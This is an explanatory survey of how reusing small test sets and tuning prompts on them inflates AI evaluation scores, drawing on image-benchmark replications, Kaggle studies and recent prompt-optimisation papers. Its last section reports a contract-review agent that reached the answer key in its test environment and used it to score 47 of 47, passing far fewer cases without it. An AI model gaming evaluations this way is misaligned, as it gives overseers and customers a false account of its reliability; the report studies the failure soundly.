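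In *Quantitative Overfitting Management*, Hubis, Wu and Zhang (2019) report that the developers they work with often ask how large a test set has to be. Their system, ease.ml/meter, lets developers read one set of cases freely and keeps a separate test set encrypted. For each new version, it returns one of a few signals showing roughly how far apart the scores on the two sets are. After an agreed number of versions, the test set becomes development data and labelers supply a new one.

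The required number of cases, *n*, depends on the permitted error *ε*, the permitted chance *δ* of exceeding it, and the number of versions *T*. Solving Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound for *n* gives ln(2/*δ*)/(2*ε*²) cases for one version and ln(2*T*/*δ*)/(2*ε*²) for *T* versions fixed in advance. If later versions depend on earlier signals, the number of possible histories replaces *T*. The table applies these formulas at 95% confidence and also shows the error they allow when a team has only 50 cases in total.

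| Way of testing | Cases for an error of 5 points | Error with 50 cases |
|---|---|---|
| One version, tested once | 738 | 19 points |
| 20 versions, all fixed in advance | 1,337 | 26 points |
| 20 adaptive versions, one reused set, two possible signals | about 3,650 | 43 points |
| 20 adaptive versions, one reused set, five possible signals | about 7,220 | 60 points |
| 20 adaptive versions, a new set for each | 26,738 in all | no useful limit |

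Reusing one protected set therefore takes far fewer cases than collecting 20 new ones. The number falls further if the system shows only the worst signal so far, to about 2,910 cases with five possible signals. With new cases, however, developers don't have to count histories, and nobody has to control what they learn from old cases. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) uses new cases and requires developers to freeze each candidate before they collect its test sample.

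A company with 40 cases has too few for any of these numbers, and the guarantees of the better-known algorithms require even more. At *n* = 50 with 20 versions, the Ladder's bound allows an error of about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, even with the best choice of margin. By comparison, an organiser who ignored the test and always displayed 0.5 could never be wrong by more than 0.5. Reducing the Ladder's bound to 0.05 for 20 versions would take a few hundred thousand cases. For Thresholdout, the constants in the proof require about 4.5 million cases, with a budget of a single correction. Dwork and colleagues write that the settings in their proof are not meant for direct use, and their experiment worked with much less noise.

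REUSE can be applied to a small suite, but it would rarely approve a change. If a team proposes one change at a time and allots half the error budget to the test, the first change has to fix eight failing cases and break none. In the twentieth round, after three earlier changes have passed, a change has to fix 29 and break none. A team with 50 cases would have too few failing cases left to meet that requirement.

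These bounds hold even for the worst possible developer, and Hoeffding's inequality also holds for systems of any accuracy. For a system that makes few mistakes, exact probabilities give tighter bounds, and the Generic Holdout can use them. Suppose a team seals 50 test cases, and a colleague runs each new version on them and reports only whether all 50 passed. The team may try up to *s* versions and stops at the first that passes. Dividing the 5% chance of error equally among the *s* attempts gives an upper bound *q* on the failure rate that satisfies (1 − *q*)^50 = 0.05/*s*.

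The bound is 5.8% for one attempt, 8.8% for five, and 11.3% for 20, which is a modest increase for so many attempts on a small test. If the colleague reports the number of passes each time, the same counting method gives a bound of about 79% after 20 attempts, because so many sequences of reports are possible. If the engineers read the failing cases, these formulas no longer give a useful bound, because the text of the cases can shape the next version in far more ways than a score can.

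The strict rule also rejects good systems. A version that is right 98% of the time passes all 50 cases only 36% of the time, so a team might prefer to allow one or two failures and accept a weaker bound. It would have to set the number of allowed failures before the first run and not change it afterward. With a few dozen cases, the practical protection is to test on the sealed set rarely and see only whether the system passed.

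## ImageNet and Kaggle: years of test reuse with little damage

From 2018 on, several groups measured how much reuse had damaged the most popular tests in machine learning, and they found little damage. Researchers had tuned image classifiers on the same public test images for about a decade, and single Kaggle competitions had received tens of thousands of submissions. In the worst case allowed by the theory of test reuse, these tests could have become useless years ago. The findings cover systems built by about 2020, mostly models trained for a single task, and not the language models that companies now build on.

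### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The direct way to look for an adaptivity gap is to collect new cases from the original source and run the old systems on them. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018) did this for CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 very small pictures in ten classes such as frogs, trucks and ships. The pictures came from a collection of 80 million images filed under about 75,000 keywords. Recht and colleagues traced each picture to its keyword and drew new ones from the most common keywords in the same proportions. The proportions matter because the mix within a class can be unusual. The most common kind of airplane in CIFAR-10, for example, is the stealth bomber. One researcher selected about 9,000 candidates using the original labelling instructions, and a second discarded the unclear ones. The team also removed near-copies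 of old pictures, and did not run any classifier until the new set of about 2,000 was complete.

All the models did worse on the new pictures, and retuning their settings recovered only about 0.6 points. But their ranking barely changed.

A year later, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) added newer CIFAR-10 models and repeated the experiment on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The researchers collected candidate pictures that had been uploaded to the photo site Flickr at about the same time as the originals. Paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform saw grids of 48 pictures and selected those that showed a named object. At least ten workers judged each picture, and the share who selected it is called its selection frequency. The researchers then chose ten pictures per class so that the selection frequencies matched those of the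 original set.

| Test | Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Rank, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1, 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110, a standard network | 93.5% | 85.2% | 23, 24 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features, an older method | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31, 31 |
| ImageNet | Best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1, 3 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152, a standard network | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21, 21 |
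| ImageNet | AlexNet, an early deep network | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64, 64 |

On ImageNet, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. The contest's more lenient measure counts a model as right if any of its five best guesses is correct. By that measure, the best model's drop was equal to about five years of progress.

### Harder images or overfitted models

Recht and colleagues split the fall in accuracy into an adaptivity gap, a distribution gap and sampling error. With 10,000 new images, sampling error is about one point, so it can't explain much. The researchers couldn't separate the other two for a single model, so they compared older models with newer ones, which came out of more rounds of tuning on the same images. If tuning had caused the fall, the newer models should have lost more than the older ones, but on the whole they lost less. Each extra point of accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 test set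 came with 1.7 extra points on the new one, and each extra point on ImageNet with 1.1.

These slopes are weaker evidence than they look. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so classifiers near the top tend to lose fewer points on any harder test. A simple model in the same paper helps correct for this. It assigns every image a difficulty and every classifier a skill, and the chance of a right answer is Φ(skill − difficulty), where Φ is the bell-curve function used earlier for the vote of coin flips. If the new images are all harder by the same amount, Φ⁻¹(accuracy) falls by the same amount for every classifier.

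For the three CIFAR-10 models in the table it falls by 0.45, 0.47 and 0.45. Their accuracy losses of 2.9, 8.3 and 12.5 points therefore correspond to nearly the same increase in difficulty, and the most recent model shows no extra loss. On ImageNet the fall grows slightly, from 0.31 for AlexNet to 0.36 for the best model, a difference equivalent to about 1.5 points of accuracy. A small adaptivity gap, chance, or a different mix of easy and hard images could explain this difference.

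Recht and colleagues also showed that accuracy depends heavily on which images are chosen. They built two more test sets, also correctly labeled, from the same pool of Flickr candidates. On images that at least 70% of workers had selected, average accuracy was 3.2 points below that on the original test set, compared with 11.8 points below for the matched set. On the images with the highest selection frequencies, it was 2.1 points above. They concluded that slightly harder images were the more likely cause of the drop on the matched set, but they could not rule out that tuning had inflated every model's score by about the same amount.

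In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues explained why the matched images were harder. Their analogy uses a pile of trick coins that always land heads and a large pile of fair coins. If you flip every coin ten times and keep only the fair coins that land heads every time, those coins have the same record as the trick coins, but they will average five heads in the next ten flips. Recht and colleagues had matched images on the votes of about ten workers, and the Flickr candidates were probably of lower quality on average than ImageNet's pictures. A candidate's high vote was therefore more likely to be due to luck than the same vote for an ImageNet picture.

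Engstrom and colleagues collected 40 new votes per image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the replacements, although the replacements had scored slightly higher in the first measurement. When they reweighted the replacements to match the originals on the new votes, the average fall in accuracy shrank from 11.7 points to 5.7. Forty votes still give a noisy estimate, and correcting for that noise with a statistical model reduced the fall to 3.6 points, give or take 1.5. The bias explains about eight of the 11.7 points.

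The correction also lowered the slope from 1.13 to 1.01 (± 0.09). Newer models now gain about as much on the new images as on the old ones, whereas they would gain clearly less if progress had come from overfitting. The remaining 3.6 points may include some adaptivity gap, along with differences between groups of workers and in how they understood the task.

Models lose more accuracy than people do on the new images. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues had five trained people label images from both sets. On the 590 object classes, human accuracy was 4% higher than the best model's on the original images and 11% higher on the new ones. Models may lose more because they are brittle or because years of tuning fitted them to the old images, and this result doesn't show which.

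### 120 Kaggle competitions

A rebuilt test set always mixes the adaptivity gap with a distribution gap. Kaggle competitions mostly avoid this because Kaggle usually splits each test set at random into public and private parts. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

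Thirty-four of these competitions used plain accuracy. In most of them, the average public and private scores were within two points of each other, and the private score was higher about as often as the public one. The researchers also looked at the top 10% of submissions, where overfitting should be worst. In the four competitions with the most submissions, the public and private scores of these top entries differed by about one point at most. Results were similar in the competitions with other scoring rules.

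There were still traces of overfitting. Roelofs and colleagues calculated how often a random split would produce a gap as large as the one they observed. Gaps that chance would rarely produce appeared too often, most often among the top submissions and least often among each team's first attempt, as one would expect from adaptivity. But the effect was tiny, and a test with 200,000 cases can detect even a tiny difference. The calculation also doesn't account for many submissions making related errors because they relied on the same software.

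Five of the 34 competitions had large gaps. In a contest on recognising surfaces with a robot, the organisers had not split the data at random. Another had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. The remaining three had very small test sets, with 90 public cases in one and 209 and 100 private cases in the others. Roelofs and colleagues treat all five as outliers, partly because the gap shrank among the very best submissions, whereas overfitting should widen it. They suggest using at least 10,000 test cases to protect against overfitting. Excluding the small contests is reasonable in a study of large ones, but they are the contests that most resemble a company's own test suite.

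Low average overfitting can also hide individual teams that tuned too hard. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a Kaggle contest on detecting the Higgs boson, with nearly 2,000 participants, in which one team adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. The team led the public leaderboard but finished eighth. *Frame geometry, fascicle extrapolation and leaderboard overfitting in muscle ultrasound* (2026) examines one entry to a contest whose public test portion had 103 images. Changes that moved the public score by more than about 0.01 tended to hold up on the private portion, while smaller ones did not. A public gain of 0.003 reflected a real improvement with a probability of only 0.6 to 0.7.

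### Why reuse did so little harm

Reusing the test set may have done little damage because many of the submitted models were similar. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller et al., 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. All the models were right on 28% of the images and wrong on another 5%. When a sample of images happens to suit one model, it tends to suit similar models too, so testing another of them adds little chance of an extreme score.

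If we ignore similarity between models, the union bound shows that ImageNet's 50,000 validation images can measure about 257,000 models to within one point, provided that the researchers fix all the models in advance. The observed similarity raises that number about fourfold. If the models also share a set of easy images and err independently on the rest, it rises to about 100 million. Automated searches produce even more similar models. In one search on CIFAR-10, 20 networks agreed on 97.5% of the images. Model similarity is the explanation with the most direct evidence, but when researchers tune adaptively, the bound must count every model they might have built, and Mania and colleagues could measure similarity only among models that exist.

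Researchers may also follow the Ladder's rule without meaning to, as Blum and Hardt suggested. Recht and colleagues found this plausible but had little evidence to favor it over the explanation that models lack variety. This explanation fits published research better than Kaggle, where contestants see an exact score for every submission and can act on very small gains, as the Higgs team and the ultrasound entrant did.

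Having many classes can also reduce overfitting from test reuse, as Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) argue in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*. On 50,000 yes/no cases, the number of right answers in a list of random guesses has a standard deviation of about 112. With 1,000 equally common classes it is about 7, because a random guess is so rarely right. The luckiest lists then score only slightly above the rest, and a developer learns less about the hidden answers from each score. The protection weakens when an attacker starts from a good classifier, which may leave only two or three plausible labels for an image. The number of classes also can't be the general explanation, since CIFAR-10 has only ten, and 40 of the 120 Kaggle competitions used a measure normally meant for yes/no problems.

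Large test sets help limit the damage, but the contestants' behaviour mattered as well. The most popular accuracy competition on Kaggle had 35,247 submissions and 249,344 public cases, or one submission for every seven cases. But a speech-recognition contest had 24,263 submissions and only 3,171 public cases. With that ratio, the vote of coin flips would score about 99% on the public cases of a yes/no test. Yet the contest's leading submissions did slightly better on the private cases than on the public ones. The contestants worked in separate teams that did not pool their scores, and they submitted trained models instead of random guesses.

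### Rankings survive where scores do not

Moritz Hardt, a co-author of several of these studies, uses their results in a general account of benchmarks, the shared tests on which researchers compare models. Hardt (2025) gives this account in the book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* and summarises it in an article of the same name for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Researchers put their test sets on the internet when, by the rules of statistics, they should have restricted access to them, yet the tests still guided a decade of progress. Hardt calls model rankings "the primary scientific export of machine learning benchmarks" and argues that benchmarks were useful because rankings carry over to new data much better than accuracy figures do.

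The most ambitious test of this idea is *ImageNot* (2024), a dataset with the scale of ImageNet but otherwise as different as possible. Its images come from a noisy crawl of the web and, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, were selected only by their captions. The main network designs of the ImageNet years, trained from scratch on this data, ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

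Hardt doubts that this stability will hold for language models. A weaker model may win because its training data resembled the test, and nobody outside the developer knows what that data was. Rankings that combine many tasks are also fragile, because adding a weak model to the comparison can change the order of the leaders. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) reports that benchmarks give contradictory rankings of language models even when they are meant to measure similar skills. It proposes training every model on the same material for a task before testing it.

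Direct repetitions of the ImageNet experiment are rarer for language. *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Miller, 2022) covers a rebuilt test set for SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, which gave no evidence of overfitting from reuse. The models in that work predate current ones. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) tested newer models on reworded questions from existing benchmarks. Scores fell, but the models' ranking largely held. Rewording tests whether a score depends on the exact text of a question, but it doesn't provide new questions.

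Leaked test data can also change how models rank. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined 20 benchmarks and found that some base models (models before any fine-tuning) could reproduce complete test questions with their reference answers. Giving no credit for those questions lowered some models' scores substantially and changed their ranking. Memorising test text is a different problem from the slow effect of tuning on scores. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) notes that earlier studies had not isolated what happens to a comparison when every model in it has been tuned on the test.

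Recent contests for language models show larger gaps than the older Kaggle average, but there is little data. In a 2025 challenge for agents that handle industrial equipment, four submissions tied for the top public score of 72.7 on planning. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) reports that one of them lost 9 points on the hidden tasks and the other three lost 18, while a submission with a public score of 45 rose to 64. The paper attributes the smaller loss to worked examples in the prompt. However, all these scores are multiples of one eleventh, so if the tasks count equally, the differences could come from one or two tasks. In *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a Kaggle entrant describes a milder case. The entrant's submission with the highest public score, 0.856, had a private score of 0.832, while the one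 with the highest private score, 0.860, had a public score of 0.844.

### What a suite of 40 cases lacks

This record offers little reassurance to the company with the support assistant. Image researchers could look up the test labels too, but they improved their models by changing a network or its training, which affected thousands of images at once. When engineers add narrow rules for single failing cases, similarity between versions of the assistant offers no protection, because two versions may behave alike in almost every conversation and differ on exactly the cases in the suite. The engineers also use each failure to decide what to write next, whereas the Ladder would ignore it. Having many possible answers doesn't help either, since that only hinders someone who has to guess.

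The suite is also 250 times smaller than the minimum Roelofs and colleagues suggest. One case is worth 2.5 points, more than the typical gap in their 34 accuracy competitions.

Finally, the company tells customers that the assistant scores 100%, which is a claim about an absolute score. In these studies, rankings held up on new pictures but absolute scores did not, even with test sets of 10,000 images or more. The best CIFAR-10 model kept its first place while its error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, and heavy tuning was probably not the main reason. If the engineers use the 40 cases only to choose between two prompts, they are relying on a ranking.

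## Prompt tuning on a few dozen cases

Product teams mostly rewrite prompts instead of training networks, and researchers have begun to measure how well a prompt tuned on a small set of cases works on other cases. Most of these studies replace the engineer with an automatic optimiser, a program that generates candidate prompts, scores them on development cases and keeps the best. Some optimisers also give a language model the failed cases and have it rewrite the prompt, which is close to what an engineer does by hand.

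### Why the best of several scores is too high

Suppose two prompts would each answer 80% of fresh cases correctly. On a small test, each scores 75% a quarter of the time, 80% half of the time and 85% a quarter of the time. A developer tests both and reports the higher score. At least one prompt scores 85% with probability 7/16, while both score 75% with probability 1/16. The reported score therefore averages 81.9%, although each prompt's score averages 80%. With ten such prompts, the reported score averages 84.7%.

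When a developer tries several prompts on the same cases and keeps the best one, its score tends to be too high, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. The prompt scored best partly by luck, and that luck doesn't carry over to new cases. If the candidates are equally good and their errors are independent, the best score is too high on average by about 0.6 standard errors for two candidates, 1.2 for five, 1.5 for ten and 2.2 for fifty. If one prompt is much better than the rest, the excess nearly disappears, because luck hardly affects which prompt scores best.

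In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) simulated fifty equally good candidates scored on 500 test cases. The winner's score was 4.3 points too high on average. The usual 95% confidence interval around that score contained the true accuracy only 49.3% of the time, and whenever it missed, the interval was too high.

### Choosing prompts for exam questions

Zhang and colleagues also tested real prompts. They used the Math and Law questions of MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions, and eleven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Two optimisers, random search and DSPy (a library that searches for instructions and worked examples), produced a shortlist of prompts for each model. The two subjects, eleven models, two optimisers and four computing budgets made 176 combinations. The optimisers worked on a small training pool,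 and the researchers scored the shortlisted prompts on a separate pool. A developer would normally report the highest of these scores.

The researchers' alternative, SIREN, keeps the choice of a prompt apart from its measurement:

1. Finish the tuning and freeze the shortlist.
2. Split the separate pool at random into two halves.
3. Score every prompt on the first half and turn the scores into weights, with more weight for better prompts.
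4. Score every prompt on the second half and average the results using those weights.
5. Repeat with new splits, ten in all, and average again.
6. Estimate the margin of error by randomly reweighting the cases 2,000 times, counting each case's effect on the weights as well as on the scores.

The weights keep the result stable when two prompts nearly tie. In a simulation of near-ties, choosing a single winner in each split gave 95% intervals that contained the true value as little as 89.8% of the time. With weights, the intervals contained it between 93.7% and 96.0% of the time.

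The table compares the highest score with a reference value, SIREN's calculation averaged over 100,000 random splits. A verdict is right if it agrees with the reference on whether tuning beat the model's default prompt. The last column compares the highest score with a simpler held-out estimate, in which a single winner from one half of the pool is scored on the other half.

| Subject and optimiser | Highest score minus reference | Right verdicts, highest score | Right verdicts, SIREN | Highest score minus held-out score of a single winner |
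|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math, random search | 3.1 points | 21 of 44 | 42 of 44 | 0.8 points |
| Math, DSPy | 1.4 points | 33 of 44 | 43 of 44 | 0.8 points |
| Law, random search | 1.9 points | 15 of 44 | 42 of 44 | 0.7 points |
| Law, DSPy | 1.0 points | 40 of 44 | 40 of 44 | 0.9 points |

The model Yi-1.5 answered 19.6% of the Math questions correctly with its default prompt. At one budget, the best DSPy prompt appeared to improve on this, scoring 21.4%, but its reference score was 19.3%, slightly below the default.

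Most of these differences come from SIREN's choice of reference rather than from the winner's curse. SIREN gives each prompt a weight proportional to e^score, with scores between 0 and 1, so a prompt that scores ten points higher than another gets only about 10% more weight. The reference is therefore close to a plain average of the whole shortlist, which the best prompt would beat even without luck. A company that deploys its best prompt needs to know how far that prompt's own score will fall.

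In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues compare each method with the expected performance of its own selection rule. By this standard, the highest score was only 0.22 points too high and gave the right verdict in 165 of 176 combinations, the same number as SIREN. Most of the reversed verdicts therefore came from comparing two different rules.

The 0.22 points are probably an underestimate. The appendix scores each prompt by its average on the same pool that was used to pick the winner, so any luck in that pool counts as quality. The last column of the table avoids this problem and gives 0.7 to 0.9 points, but this is a slight overestimate because half a pool is a weaker basis for choosing a prompt. The true figure is probably somewhere between 0.2 and 0.9 points.

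That is small because the pools were large. MMLU-Pro has 1,101 Law questions. In another of the paper's experiments, the researchers used only 64 programming tasks to choose among ten settings of a model's temperature, which controls how random its output is. The highest score there was 3.1 points above the held-out score of a single winner.

A product team has even fewer cases. In the earlier example of 50 similar prompt versions tested on 50 cases, choosing the best version inflated the score by about five points.

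### Gains that shrink on new cases

Tuning can still be worthwhile despite selection bias of this size. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) tuned an agent that searches a fixed collection of documents and writes a report with citations. Their optimiser, GEPA, has a language model read the full record of a few attempts and comments on what went wrong, then propose a new prompt. GEPA learned from 24 training tasks and chose among the candidate prompts by their scores on 24 validation tasks. The researchers then tested the winning prompt on 500 tasks that shared no topic with the other 48.

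The score runs from 0 to 1. A wrong answer gets 0, and a right one earns credit for the quality of its citations. On the 500 new tasks, tuning raised the average from 0.702 to 0.781, with a 95% confidence interval for the gain of 0.051 to 0.107. The tuned prompt raised the score on 287 tasks and lowered it on 147. On the validation tasks the gain was 0.202, so a team that reported that figure would have overstated the improvement by a factor of 2.6.

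Two further runs also produced real gains, but the difference between the validation gain and the held-out gain ranged from 0.034 to 0.160 across all three runs. Lumer and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to choosing a winner on 24 tasks with a noisy LLM judge. Their figures fit this explanation. The change per task had a standard deviation of about 0.32, so an average over 24 tasks has a standard error of about 0.065. The three differences are between half and two and a half standard errors, all in the direction that selection would produce.

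The kind of feedback also mattered. GEPA's prompts gained 0.075 on a held-out set of 120 tasks when it received separate comments on links, relevance and factual support, and lost 0.021 when it received a single number. Each figure averages only two runs, but the difference suggests that a team should read its development cases closely and restrict only the information it takes from the holdout.

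A small set can also fail to distinguish a good change from a bad one. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) tuned a panel of three agents that decides whether a piece of evidence supports a claim. The agents share one model but act as a skeptic, an advocate and a domain expert. Ji rewrote their prompts one at a time, in several orders, using 24 development cases. The prompts from the skeptic-first and expert-first orders both scored 16 out of 24, one more than the original prompts. On 120 held-out cases, the skeptic-first prompts scored 59.2% and the expert-first prompts scored 50.8%, compared with 53.3% for the original prompts.

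A difference of 8.3 points is two cases out of 24, and a score of 16 out of 24 has a standard error of almost ten points. The development set was therefore unlikely to distinguish the two sequences. The original prompts also scored nine points lower on the held-out cases than on the development cases, although nobody had tuned them on either set. Chance or a harder mix of cases must explain that fall, so a drop from development to held-out scores doesn't prove overfitting.

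Even for the better sequence, the evidence of a real gain is weak. It corrected seven of the 120 answers and made no correct answer wrong, and it gained five points on a second set of 120 cases. But Ji tried seven alternatives, and the first result is no longer statistically significant after correcting for that number. Repeated runs of the original prompts also varied by about 3.3 points. In all seven corrected cases, the original panel had abstained and the new one gave an answer.

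Results varied in other experiments. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), 17 edited prompts raised accuracy by an average of 7.9 points on validation cases and 5.2 on test cases, but three of the 12 prompts that improved on validation cases did not improve on test cases. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) compares eight optimiser runs, including one with a large reversal. The table gives these results on a scale of 0 to 100.

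| Tuning run | Gain on the cases used for tuning or selection | Gain on held-out cases |
|---|---|---|
| Lumer and colleagues, first run | 20.2 | 7.9 |
| Lumer and colleagues, second run | 29.0 | 13.0 |
| Lumer and colleagues, third run | 14.7 | 11.2 |
| Ji, skeptic first | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| Ji, domain expert first | 4.2 | −2.5 |
| *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, average of 17 prompts | 7.9 | 5.2 |
| *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, largest reversal | 15.6 | −3.2 |

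A larger development set can make the gap hard to detect. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (2026) describes an automatic loop that refined prompts for extracting facts from hospital discharge notes. Results were similar on the 150 notes used for tuning and on 150 held-out notes, and stayed similar on samples of 1,000 and 5,000. However, the study measured how closely the outputs of different prompts matched, and different prompts can produce the same wrong answer.

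### Narrow rules and general advice

Tuned prompts also tend to grow. In Lumer and colleagues' first run, the two prompts went from 1,069 words to 3,611, and nearly half of the final text was questions from the training tasks with their answers and sources. Including these answers helped little, even on the 24 training questions, where the tuned prompts gained only 0.090, about the same as on new topics. The agent had already answered 92% of those questions correctly before tuning, which left little room to improve. A company could expect a bigger effect on cases its product fails if it wrote the answers to those cases into its prompt.

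The useful part of the prompt was a few general rules, such as putting the answer first, attaching one citation to each claim and checking that the cited page supports it. On 100 held-out tasks, a version without the answer key achieved 57% of the full prompt's gain. With so few tasks, though, it was not statistically significantly better than the original prompt or worse than the full one.

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TextReg*, study how such text accumulates. Their example is a prompt for counting objects. An instruction to list every item before counting applies to any input, while an instruction to treat tomatoes as vegetables helps only when tomatoes appear. They define a prompt's inefficiency as

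length × (1 − average scope),

where length is the number of tokens (the word fragments a model reads) and scope is a number from 0 to 1 for how widely an instruction applies. A long prompt made of narrow rules therefore scores worst. Nobody can measure scope directly, so their method, TextReg, asks a language model whether a proposed correction is a general rule, a patch for one case or a matter of style. It keeps only the general rules, and asks for a shorter or broader rewrite when an edit makes the prompt much longer or narrower.

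Fu and colleagues tuned prompts on logic puzzles with three objects and on school mathematics problems. They then tested the prompts on puzzles with five or seven objects and on other arithmetic sets, using four small models that had not answered the questions during tuning. Prompts from TextGrad, an existing optimiser, did worse than a standard untuned prompt in 14 of 24 combinations of model and task. The largest loss was 10.9 points and the largest gain was 18.2. TextReg beat TextGrad in 23 of the 24 combinations.

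The new puzzles were harder than the ones used for tuning, so these losses are part of the distribution gap. Fu and colleagues note that a prompt can stay accurate on fresh cases from the original source and still fail on such variants. Similarly, testing on held-out complaints would not catch a rule that helps with complaints but causes errors in ordinary conversations.

General advice can also make results worse. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) tested five versions of a prompt on two small open-weight models, using three suites of 30 cases each. One suite tested extracting data in a strict format, another answering questions from supplied documents with citations, and the third following instructions on matters such as length and layout. The table shows how many cases Qwen 2.5, one of the models, passed with three of the prompts.

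| Suite | Basic prompt | With generic rules added | With a full "improved" system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data extraction | 4 of 30 | 22 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Answers with citations | 26 of 30 | 9 of 30 | 16 of 30 |
| Following instructions | 20 of 30 | 17 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Total | 50 of 90 | 48 of 90 | 65 of 90 |

A team that looked only at the total would conclude that the generic rules made almost no difference, even though they improved results on one task and worsened them on another. It would adopt the full system prompt and lose ten of the 26 cited answers that used to pass. With the other model, Llama 3, the same rules raised the citation score from 19 to 22, so advice that works for one model may not work for another.

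Commey wrote the prompts, the cases and the checks, generated many of the cases from templates, and ran each case once. The basic prompt was deliberately simple, which makes the gains in extraction look large. The counts can't predict a real product's reliability, but a fall from 26 to 9 is too large to dismiss as noise. A regression suite that scored each task separately would have caught the fall before release.

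### A fix for every failing case

None of these studies measures a team that reads each failing case, writes a fix for it and continues until the whole suite passes. An optimiser usually keeps a change only if the total score improves, and it stops when its budget runs out. The support assistant's engineers stopped when no failures remained, so their adaptivity gap could be larger than the few points due to selection, or smaller if most of their fixes were general.

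*Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026) describes the closest procedure, in which a language model, instead of engineers, sees the failing tests and rewrites the agent's prompt. Between 30% and 60% of the tests stay hidden from the model. The hidden tests include paraphrases of the visible cases and boundary values, such as an order exactly at the refund limit. The share of them that pass measures how well the fixes extend beyond the cases that prompted them. In the mode for real products, however, any hidden test that fails becomes visible and the model revises the prompt again, so the team needs a new hidden test to replace it.

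In *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026), language models wrote programs against visible tests of function and security, and in some setups revised them after failures. Depending on the method, between 5.6% and 18.8% of the programs that passed every visible test failed hidden ones. In one setup all 55 programs passed the visible tests at the first attempt, so the model revised none of them, but five failed the hidden tests. Tuning can't have caused those five failures. They occurred because the visible tests didn't cover the inputs that broke the programs.

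## A contract-review agent that scored 47 out of 47

A program can pass every visible test because the tests leave something out or because it has access to the answers. The second happened with an agent that reviews commercial contracts. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes this case and ten other kinds of evaluation failure from several months of running automatic prompt improvement in production.

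### Ten suites and a tuning loop

The report covers ten suites of 9 to 100 cases. Nine concern contracts, and in the tenth a language model rates the quality of 54 software repositories. In the seven compliance suites, each case is a contract clause. A human reviewer has recorded whether the clause breaks the company's policy, which words are at fault, and why, and the agent is scored separately on each of the three. Code checks the decision and the quoted words, and an LLM judge decides whether the agent's reasoning is equivalent to the reviewer's. In the two larger contract suites, the agent responds in free text, and an LLM judge compares its findings with a written description of what they should contain.

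Between runs, language models rewrite the agent's prompt. One model diagnoses the failed cases, a second drafts a small change, and a third reviews the draft. A coordinating agent then applies the change, reruns the tuning cases, and keeps the new prompt if the pass rate has not fallen. Testing uses almost all of the tokens. In one run with 100 cases, the three models used about 15,000 tokens and the tests used about 45 million.

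Over roughly fifty rounds, the system rejected or reversed 13 changes. Six of them had passed the model's review, and only a rerun of the tests showed that they lowered the pass rate, in one suite from 88.9% to 33.3%.

The evidence is limited. Wahi is the only author, outsiders can't repeat the work because the systems are internal, and all the models belong to one family. Each pass rate comes from a single run, although rerunning an unchanged suite usually changed the result by at most one case. Wahi noted these failures while pursuing other goals, so the report shows that they happen but not how often.

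### Perfect scores in six suites

The agent scored 47 out of 47 on a suite of contract-analysis cases. It could access the answers from the test environment, and it had used them. When it could no longer access the answer key, the same skill passed 32 cases, or 68.1%. Five other suites had the same fault.

| Suite | Cases | Score with answers in reach | Score without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial contract analysis | 47 | 100% | 68.1% |
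| Co-employment risk | 19 | 100% | 78.9% |
| Template completeness | 18 | 100% | 83.3% |
| Deliverables language | 17 | 100% | 70.6% |
| Scope misclassification | 17 | 100% | 35.3% |
| Policy placement | 9 | 100% | 88.9% |

Overall, the agent passed all 127 cases when it could access the answers and 88 when it could not. A skill that failed one case in nine without the answers and another that failed nearly two in three both got perfect scores with them.

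The clean scores may be a little low because Wahi also took away the agent's tools to put the answers out of reach. At one point, four cases timed out because the prompt told the agent to consult a reference document it could no longer open. Four more passes would still raise the score on the 47-case suite to only 76.6%.

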